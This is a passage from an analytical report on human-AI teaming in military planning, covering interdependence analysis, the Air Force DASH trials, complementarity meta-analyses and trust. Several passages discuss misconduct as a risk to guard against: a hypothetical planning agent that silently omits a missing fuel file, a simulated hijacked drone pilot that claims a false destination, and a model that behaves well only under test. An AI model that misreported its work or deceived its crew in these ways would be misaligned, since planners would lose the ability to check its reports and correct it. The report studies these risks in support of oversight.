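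Marines in an ambush have no time to study a display or type a command. They can still coordinate because they have practised the drill and know what the others will do. A robot on their team has to learn the same drill, so that its predictability makes up for the lack of observability and directability. Headquarters staff have more time, but when they are under pressure, an agent that always presents its fuel check in the same order is easier to use than one that writes a new kind of report each time.

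Beierl and Tschirley's thesis, which Wilcox and Chenoweth listed in 2017 as related work in progress, examined situation awareness in the same programme. Fout and Ploski's *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (2018) continued the series and studied communication and situational awareness.

The most detailed application is by Drake and colleagues, five US Army majors who studied a Marine Corps mission to find targets and coordinate attacks on them. The mission team consisted of an aircraft's crew, the drone the aircraft launches and a ground control station. The majors divided the mission into 17 main tasks, 33 subtasks and 85 required capacities, and compared an arrangement led by the drone with one led by the aircraft.

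Some of the resulting requirements are specific enough to build. The crew and the ground station must be able to edit the drone's reports before they go up the chain of command, because the pilots may know that two trucks the drone reported as "unknown" belong to friendly civilians. Sending continuous video over hundreds of miles is impractical, so the drone might send a small still picture of a target, but it has to store the full recording for later. The drone carries no weapons in this scenario, and the crew makes the final decision to destroy a target, but the drone needs data on which weapons the crew's aircraft has left to recommend one.

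Other requirements are much vaguer. Drake and colleagues ask for a digital network that ensures humans and AI understand updated mission data "instantaneously", which gives an engineer little to build from. They also recommend that the Marine Corps emphasise "achieving Level 4 autonomy", which is odd because the inventors of the method they used think levels of autonomy are a poor basis for design.

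### Limits of the method

The colour ratings are the opinions of whoever fills in the table. Yellow covers both an agent that misreads the commander's intent in one plan in a hundred and one that misreads it in every third plan, although the two need different supervision. The table also has no column for the harm a mistake would do. A designer can test the agent to support a rating, but it is harder to test how well a tired planner will catch the agent's errors.

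Experts can also disagree about what the categories mean. Drake and colleagues classify having enough energy to fly home as a requirement for directability. If it counts because a drone with an empty battery cannot follow an order to return, almost any part of the machine would count too. Zach adapted the table and its colour scheme to suit the Marine Corps programme, so a colour may not mean quite the same thing in one study as in another. A simple check would be to have two groups of experts fill in the same table separately and count how often they agree.

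Ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues point out that their table describes one moment in the robot's development, since the operator could not see the hose until the team built a video display. A staff that uses a commercial AI model would have to review its ratings whenever the company changes the model, because the new version may be better at calculating fuel but worse at signalling that it needs help.

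The tables also grow quickly. With 85 capacities, two arrangements and three parties, the drone study required 510 ratings. If every party takes a turn as the performer, the number of ratings is the number of capacities multiplied by the square of the number of parties. For the same 85 capacities, three parties would then need 765 ratings, and a headquarters with ten parties, counting both cells and agents, would need 8,500. Designers have to limit the analysis to the tasks where a failure would matter most, and the method includes little guidance on choosing them.

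The best evidence that the method improves results is still the 2013 contest. Twenty-six teams qualified, and the team of Johnson and colleagues won with 52 points out of 60, against the runner-up's 39. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, which fits the explanation that the team did well by recovering from trouble. But one win is not enough to separate the effect of the method from the skill of its users, who had also invented it. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it.

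The military studies show that officers can use interdependence analysis to produce long lists of requirements. They provide much less evidence that machines built to those lists would perform better. Drake and colleagues designed an experiment for later researchers to run, in which ten two-person crews would control a simulated drone themselves and ten would work with an autonomous drone that recommends changes to its route. The experiment would usefully compare remote control with teaming, but it would not test interdependence analysis. To test the method, two groups of engineers would have to design controls for the same drone, one with the method and one without, and crews would have to fly the drone with both sets of controls.

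### Whether the machine reports faithfully

Interdependence analysis also assumes that a machine reports its own status truthfully. A designer can require an agent to show the planner any problem with the fuel data. The requirement then counts as met in the table once the screen has a field for such problems, but the field does not help the planner if the agent leaves it blank.

In the 2013 contest, the operator placed a virtual hose on the display to tell the robot where the real one was. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose no longer lined up with the data from the robot's sensors. The operator could see the error by comparing the two, so the robot did not have to detect or report it. Johnson and colleagues count 34 corrections of this kind.

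An AI agent based on a language model usually relies on the same model to report on its work. If the report omits an obstacle, such as a missing file, the planner may have no other source to check it against.

An omission of this kind would be easy to overlook in the worked example. Suppose the file with the brigade's current fuel stocks is missing, and the agent uses last week's figure of 120,000 litres without saying so. The real stock is 100,000 litres. The agent's arithmetic is correct and the report looks complete, but the northern route appears to leave 25,000 litres when it would leave 5,000. Cohen and Levesque's account of shared intention requires partners to tell each other when a goal is out of reach. By that account, the agent has failed as a partner even though it made no false statement about the route.

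A newer model might plan better than its predecessor but report fewer of its problems, so designers cannot assume that more capable models will be more observable.

An army can add instructions to an agent far more easily than it can retrain a model. The instructions might require the planning agent to list every file it looked for and did not find. But the planner would still depend on the agent to follow the instructions. It would be safer for ordinary software to record which files the agent opened and to print the date of the fuel data on the plan.

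Interdependence analysis can cover this if designers treat reporting as a task that someone may do badly. "Report missing information" would then have its own row in the table, with the agent rated yellow. As helpers, the planner would probably be rated red, because the planner has no independent way to know that a file is missing, and the record-keeping program would be rated yellow. The designers could check the agent's rating by deliberately removing files and counting how often it reports the loss. The count would also help with trust calibration, the matching of people's trust to what a system can do.

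## How well people and AI perform together

A team designed to meet every requirement in an interdependence table can still perform worse than its AI would alone. Joint performance is how well people and AI do a task together, measured, for example, by the share of their plans that would work or the time they take to produce one. Complementarity means that people and AI perform better together than either would alone.

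### Complementarity and the three-arm test

Many experiments test whether people do better with AI than without it, which is an easier standard to meet than complementarity. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this improvement "human augmentation". They use "synergy" to mean complementarity, where the combination also outperforms the AI alone.

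A test of complementarity must compare how well people alone, AI alone and both together do the same task. Suppose a staff produces workable plans 60 per cent of the time by itself and 75 per cent of the time with an agent. An army that tested only those two conditions would correctly conclude that the agent helps the staff. But if the agent alone would have produced workable plans 85 per cent of the time, involving the staff lowers the success rate, and the army would not know. Leaving out the test of people alone can hide the opposite problem, in which a mediocre agent makes a good staff perform worse.

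Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that produced both outcomes. Participants saw a problem and an AI's answer, then made the final choice. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with the AI's help than without it, but still 4 points lower than the AI alone. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

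Both tasks left room for a team to outperform both its human and AI members. If people and AI made independent mistakes, at least one of them would have judged 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds correctly. The bird teams came close to that ceiling, while the review teams scored below the AI alone. The ceiling is lower when people and AI make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that their judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If a planner and a language model learned tactics from the same field manuals, they could easily overlook the same danger.

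The test makes sense only for tasks that the person and the AI can each do alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues excluded all other tasks. In Johnson and Bradshaw's terms, it measures the value of optional interdependence. Where interdependence is required, neither the person nor the AI can finish the task alone, so any team that finishes it passes the test.

### The US Air Force trials

The closest military evidence comes from a series of US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, which lasts about two weeks, software developers in Las Vegas work beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The developers build tools for a small part of the battle managers' work, and the battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 such parts, according to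 DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

DASH 1, held in April 2025, concerned how to respond to something that appears on the map, such as whether to attack, rescue or resupply it. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario unaided, then similar scenarios with the new tools. The human-machine team made decisions about seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions.

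The Air Force also said that the software's errors were on a par with people's, but it gave no error rate for the team. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, since the unaided phase always came first.

The task in DASH 2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. The tools ranked their solutions so that nobody had to read them all, which left much of the choice to the software.

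The final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools on both quality and speed, but the official account gives no quality score for people using the tools. The speed figures are also hard to reconcile. DefenseScoop quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying the machines were sixteen times faster, which would mean people needed less than three minutes. A battle manager at the trial told the same outlet that the unaided process took about ten minutes. The two were probably timing different things.

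In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, British and Canadian participants had to generate whole courses of action, such as a plan for moving aircraft to new bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, and that tools could generate options in under a minute. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable. These figures compare the tools with people and don't measure how well they performed together. Participants did work with the tools, and one lieutenant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point, but the Air Force published no score for what the crews produced from it.

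The comparison between software and people was itself unequal, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned several services. Most of them knew only air operations, and one had just two years' training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could process them. The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with people in general rather than with the best crew. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that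 a force can execute.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of these tasks in a larger trial called MASH. One tool identified possible actions, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last built courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain who said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, but a week later, with the tool, completed five or six in about the same time. This compares people alone with people and AI together, but it is one participant's estimate, made after a week of practice, and it covers only speed. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared.

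Errors also build up when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrects errors between steps, the chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the chain is right about a third of the time. A person who catches errors between steps could therefore be more useful than one who checks a single tool's output, though the Air Force has not released figures to confirm this.

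The July 2026 DASH put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools, and software that assessed each run as it happened. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force announced the results on 8 September, but the announcement contains no performance figures.

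| Trial | Published for people alone | Published for AI alone | Published for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Only as a baseline for ratios | Number of valid solutions, errors | Speed |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | One participant's estimate of speed | Speed, number of options, accuracy | No score |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Speed and validity | Speed and validity | No score |
| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's estimate of speed | No score | The same captain's estimate |
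| DASH, July 2026 | No score | No score | No score |

No trial in the series has published a quality score for people and AI together, so the series cannot yet show whether they do better together than either does alone. The trials do give good reason to think that the tools save time, which is usually what armed forces want first.

A smaller Brazilian study also tested people and AI separately, not together. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and an AI system the same ten questions on the theory behind identifying radars and antennas. Both scored eight out of ten. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the system took 7.1. The researchers describe the trial as a baseline and plan to test analysts working with the system later.

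### What a reviewer adds and costs

A hypothetical example can suggest what the missing arm of DASH 3 might have looked like. Suppose an officer reviews 100 options from an agent, 97 of them valid, and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the valid options while catching half of the invalid ones. On average, the officer would discard 9.7 valid options and 1.5 invalid ones.

| | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
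|---|---|---|
| Valid options kept | 97 | 87.3 |
| Invalid options kept | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of kept options that are valid | 97% | 98.3% |
| Options correctly kept or rejected | 97 | 88.8 |

The officer's review slightly raises the share of kept options that are valid, but it causes many more options to be wrongly kept or rejected overall. Which measure matters more depends on what the options are for. If a commander needs one plan and has dozens to choose from, losing ten good ones does almost no harm, and the chance that a randomly chosen plan is invalid falls from 3 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If each option answers a separate emergency, about ten units go without a sound plan so that one or two can avoid a bad one. The officer rejects six or seven valid options for every invalid one, so the review is worthwhile only if a bad plan does more than six or seven times as much harm as the loss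 of a good one.

The same officer would clearly improve the results of a less accurate machine. If only 70 of the 100 options were valid, as with one company's tool in DASH 2, the officer would judge 78 correctly, compared with 70 if every option were accepted. In general, if a share *v* of the options is valid, the officer gets 0.9*v* + 0.5(1 − *v*) of them right, which is more than *v* only when *v* is below about 83 per cent. To match a machine that is right 97 per cent of the time, an officer who catches half of its errors could wrongly reject no more than about 1.5 per cent of its valid options, and few people are still that careful by the hundredth plan of the day.

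So far the officer can only accept or reject each option. If the officer could instead send a doubtful option back with a question, and the agent repaired the invalid ones and returned the others unchanged, the team would keep all 97 valid options. The agent would also repair 1.5 of the invalid ones, giving the team 98.5 valid options out of 100. That beats the agent alone on every measure in the table, with no improvement in the officer's judgement. This is the best quantitative argument for directability, though it assumes that the agent won't change a valid option just because an officer questions it.

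### What the meta-analyses found

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had the three arms. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Results varied widely between experiments, and one of two features that explained some of the variation was whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Similarly, an officer would improve the plans of a weak planning agent but worsen those of a strong one.

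The other feature was the type of task. The estimated effect of combining people and AI was negative for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It was positive for creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (*g* = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 of the 370 measured effects and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. A headquarters does both, since drafting a course of action is closer to a creative task and choosing one is a decision. The results give some reason to expect more from officers who draft with an agent than from officers who only choose among its drafts.

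In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The average therefore reflects teams in which the AI suggests and the person decides, and is little evidence about the closer joint work that Johnson and Bradshaw have in mind.

Later work has qualified this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn, for instance from feedback on whether their answers were right. It found tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together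 in experiments that did give people that chance. A military crew that trains with a tool for months may learn when the tool is likely to fail, which a participant in a one-hour experiment cannot do.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating successor to the same three researchers' earlier analysis. It uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Hardly any of these papers were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

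Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the new analysis came with a score for the AI alone. The rest, more than 90%, cannot show whether people added anything to the AI's performance. The lack of an AI-only score is also the main weakness of DASH 1 and MASH.

People and AI performed better together when they handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. It fits the logic of interdependence analysis.

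People can also score better with AI simply by copying its answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates that working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points, and that working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. To separate copying from collaboration, the researchers split the problems into those the AI could solve alone and those it could not, where it had no correct answer to copy. They conclude that the benefit depends on people's skill at drawing out useful information, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree, rather than on passively accepting its answers. If they are right, an army could gain as much from training officers to question an agent as from buying a better one.

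### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Most experiments in the meta-analyses pair one person with one AI on a short task. A series of studies at a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, comes closer to a command team because an AI agent took one of three jobs in a crew that controlled a simulated reconnaissance drone. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot agreed on a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good. They communicated by typed messages.

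*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the main comparison, in which 30 crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten crews the pilot was an ordinary participant, in ten it was a software agent built on a model of human thought, and in ten it was a trained experimenter who asked for and passed on information at the right moments.

| Pilot | Crew's score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets |
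|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participant | 249 | 765 | 866 |
| Software agent | 293 | 608 | 820 |
| Trained experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 |

Crews with the agent did about as well overall as crews of three ordinary participants (the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant). But they took longer to get a good picture at each target, and the agent flew worse than the ordinary participants. In earlier tests with simple software partners, the same agent had scored 889, better than the average person. Its score fell to 608 in the crews, so an army that had tested it only by itself would have badly overestimated it. Part of the drop came from technical faults, as the agent stopped communicating altogether in four missions. The rest is at least consistent with the researchers' prediction that the agent would do better by itself than in a team.

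The agent's main weakness was that it rarely told the others what they needed before they asked. Crews with the agent exchanged an average of 14.9 status updates, compared with 19.3 in crews of ordinary participants and 25.5 in crews with the trained experimenter. Crews with the agent also repeated requests more often. Unprompted updates are a form of optional interdependence, and the crews with the agent, which had fewer of them, worked more slowly.

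Crews that included the trained experimenter scored 60 per cent more than the ordinary ones, although their other two members were also novices. The experimenter's timely messages may not explain the whole difference, because the experimenter was also a better pilot. To separate the effects of communication and piloting, the researchers would have needed a pilot who flew just as well but communicated no better than a novice.

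*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) brings this study together with two others. In one of those two, researchers told half of 20 crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent when it was another participant. This belief led those crews to like the pilot more and feel less burdened than the others, but also to plan less and take longer at the targets.

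The researchers also measured how regularly the crews' message patterns repeated. Crews with the agent communicated rigidly, while crews of ordinary participants communicated erratically. The trained experimenter's crews fell in between and performed best. Rigidity is a handicap when something unexpected happens, because the crew has to change who talks to whom. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of equivalent crews in shipping, also finds that teams with autonomous members struggle to reorganise when they meet new problems, though it draws partly on the same aircraft research.

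The third study examined how crews recover from failures. Twenty crews flew ten missions with a pilot played by an experimenter, who imitated the agent's limited way of communicating. Sometimes a display lost information, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what came next. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a dangerous site while claiming to go elsewhere. With practice, the crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures, and they coped poorly with the attack.

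None of these studies included a crew in which software filled all three seats, so they cannot test complementarity for the crew as a whole. The agent also needed carefully worded messages, and the researchers gave its human partners a template. A current language model would interpret ordinary messages easily. It is less certain whether it would send information at the right time without being asked, because that also depends on tracking what the others are doing.

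### If the machine is better alone

The results so far support a serious objection to Johnson and Bradshaw. If an agent plans better alone than with a staff, every question, check and correction takes time and makes the plan worse. On this view, designers should remove interdependence as soon as the machine is good enough.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it had 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that did far better than they did. Better models make this problem worse, because teams of people and AI tend to fall furthest short of the AI alone where the AI is better than the people. The comparison of teamwork with insurance is also less reassuring as models improve, since an army would accept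 worse performance on every plan to guard against errors that were becoming rarer.

The chess example that supporters of human-machine teams used to cite shows augmentation, but it does not show that the people added anything to the computer. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, call it a classic example that novices working with a computer can beat master players, but those masters played without a computer.

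A better argument for teams is that wars are full of situations that are new to the AI. Lyons and colleagues expect teams to be most useful under high uncertainty and in open-ended missions, where nobody can specify everything beforehand. But the direct evidence is discouraging. In a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias*, teams did not outperform the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even when the examples were unlike those it had been trained on. In DASH 3, unfamiliar problems seem to have reduced people's performance more than that of the best software.

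The experimenters did not set out in either case, though, to give people an important fact that the machine lacked. A planner who has just heard by radio that a bridge is weak can improve a plan even if the agent is otherwise the better planner. The Air Force could test this by sending some crews a message that the tool does not receive, then comparing their plans with the tool's. If the crews still did worse, the case for keeping them in the planning would be much weaker.

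Deception is another reason to keep people involved, since an enemy may plant decoys or tamper with the machine. The closest test is the cyber-attack on the drone crews, and most of the evidence suggests that people handled it badly. But a hijacked AI pilot will not report the attack, so even a crew that noticed one attack in five would be better than no crew. The test was also harsh, because student volunteers faced the attack only once, late in their busiest mission. Nobody has yet shown how good trained staff officers would be at detecting a planning agent that an enemy had corrupted.

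An enemy can also cut the network, which would leave a headquarters without any agent that runs on distant servers. The Brazilian system avoids this risk because it ran without an internet connection, on a computer with a laptop's graphics chip, and it still matched the analysts' score. But a local machine can break or lose power, and staff then have to plan by hand. The drone crews got better at handling display failures, which suggests that people can learn to recover from such losses. A headquarters would need to know how its staff perform when the tools stop working halfway through a run, but the published accounts of DASH describe no such run.

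The final reply is that people have to set the goals. Somebody has to decide what counts as valid, including how many aircraft a commander may risk and how much danger to civilians is acceptable, before 97 per cent of a tool's options can be judged valid. No accuracy score can refute this, because the score depends on the goal. The argument gives people a reason to state the aim and the limits, and to change them when the situation changes. It does not justify reviewing every option the machine produces, though its defenders sometimes want it to.

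The Air Force plans to make the trials harder. Ohlund says that future ones will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which operators have to weigh trade-offs. The three-arm test will then need judges to decide which plans are good. If experienced commanders disagree, one could judge the team's plan better than the machine's while another judges it worse.

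## Trust, delegation and the commander's responsibility

Even if an agent usually plans better than the staff, someone has to decide which of its plans to accept without checking every figure. Johnson and Bradshaw explain such decisions with a model of trust adapted from one that Roger Mayer and other management researchers developed for people in organisations.

### Trust as a risk someone takes

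In Johnson and Bradshaw's account, trust exists only when somebody takes a risk by relying on another party. An officer who praises an agent but recalculates all its fuel figures does not trust it with fuel. To trust it, the officer would have to send out the trucks on the agent's figures. The outcome should then change how far the officer relies on the agent next time.

The risk of delegating to an agent depends on how well the officer can see, predict and direct what it does. If an agent schedules fuel convoys for three battalions, for example, the officer needs to see which stocks it counted and how old the figures are, and to predict whether it will stop or use an estimate when a report is missing. The officer also needs to be able to recall one convoy without cancelling the others. An officer who can do so can reasonably rely on a less accurate agent, because a mistake does less harm.

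When failures are rare, an officer learns slowly from outcomes how reliable an agent is. If an agent has produced 50 plans without a serious error, its true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, since an agent with that rate would do the same about one time in twenty. The officer would need to see about 300 plans without a serious error to be equally sure that the rate was below 1 per cent.

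Officers can also correct too much trust in an AI agent more easily than too little, because they see the results only of the plans they accept. They learn that a plan was bad when the tanks run out of fuel, but they never find out that a good plan they rejected would have worked.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

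Trusting a machine too much or too little can get people killed. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as a case of aversion, or too little trust. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

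In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the simple military task of identifying an aircraft in a picture as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most, while those with less or more relied on it less. Few participants knew a lot about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about it correctly.

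Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

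In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate, after adjustment, that cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing, as they should if their trust is well placed.

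The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion much more common than bias. That figure is doubtful. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The paper reports 1,592, so the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

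The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to switch to a tested adviser's answer. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and they suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it. But the cadets also took the test three years later and came from one country instead of nine.

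People may behave differently when deciding on air strikes than when sorting pictures. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested this with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against drawing too much from a single study.

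Participants relied on the AI less than on people, but the comparison does not show whether they relied on either too much. Suppose an officer approves 80 of every 100 strikes that colleagues recommend and 70 of every 100 that a machine recommends, when only 50 of each are sound. The officer is averse to the machine but still approves too many of its strikes.

Similarly, extra detail is useful only if it helps people tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

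Participants in an experiment also know that researchers will look at their answers. A reader's comment on Schneier's post notes that *Black Box Warfare* cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli AI system that suggested people to target in Gaza, which say many officers approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of this kind were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders who chose that level made the important decision, not the officers who reviewed each name.

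*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which varied several features of an imaginary AI system at once to find out which ones mattered. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, stayed under some human control and was subject to international oversight. An earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), adds that service members on the whole question the merits of human-machine teaming in a war with a near-equal opponent. Such surveys record what officers think they would accept, but the respondents take no risk, so they are not trusting the AI in Johnson and Bradshaw's sense.

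These studies give little support to the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. They are weaker evidence that soldiers will catch a machine's mistakes after months of seeing it get things right, because the cadets finished the whole survey in about 12 minutes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

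### The operations against Iran and the Air Force's agents

American forces used AI on a large scale against Iran in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites reported totals of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources and ranked targets. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, added another layer of reasoning.

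Admiral Brad Cooper, now head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said it had cut the time needed to get intelligence on threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

These commanders' accounts of speed don't show how carefully people reviewed the AI's recommendations. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, too fast for a single reviewer. But a hundred reviewers working around the clock could have spent more than two hours on each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. To judge the review, one would need to know how many people did it, what evidence they saw, how long they took and how many recommendations they rejected.

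Commentators have drawn conclusions without such figures. Brennan argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement may become "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them. Both are reasonable arguments about a risk, but neither is evidence of what reviewers did.

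Shereshevsky argues that AI could raise total destruction far beyond anything possible before, even if reviewers approved each attack correctly. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. A human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system that found 50 a day would identify more than 18,000. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that states might seek as much destruction without AI. But a commander who delegates the search for targets still has to decide how many lawful targets to attack, because people who review single targets do not make that decision.

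The US Air Force is considering how far to trust AI agents in its future plans. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Comfort is a poor aim if it means relying on an agent regardless of its record. Permissions are more useful because they can specify in advance which risks an airman may take based on an agent's recommendation.

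Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a paper in the Air Force Fellows series, proposes judging language models by character, competence and control. Armed forces can test competence directly, but character is harder to assess because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in use. Control partly substitutes for trust, since an officer who can stop each of the model's actions needs to trust it less.

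### Whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command

Commanders who practise mission command take this kind of risk with their subordinates. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine could be the subordinate. They compare their ratings with those of Robert Bunker, who assessed armed robots for the Association of the United States Army in 2020.

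| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

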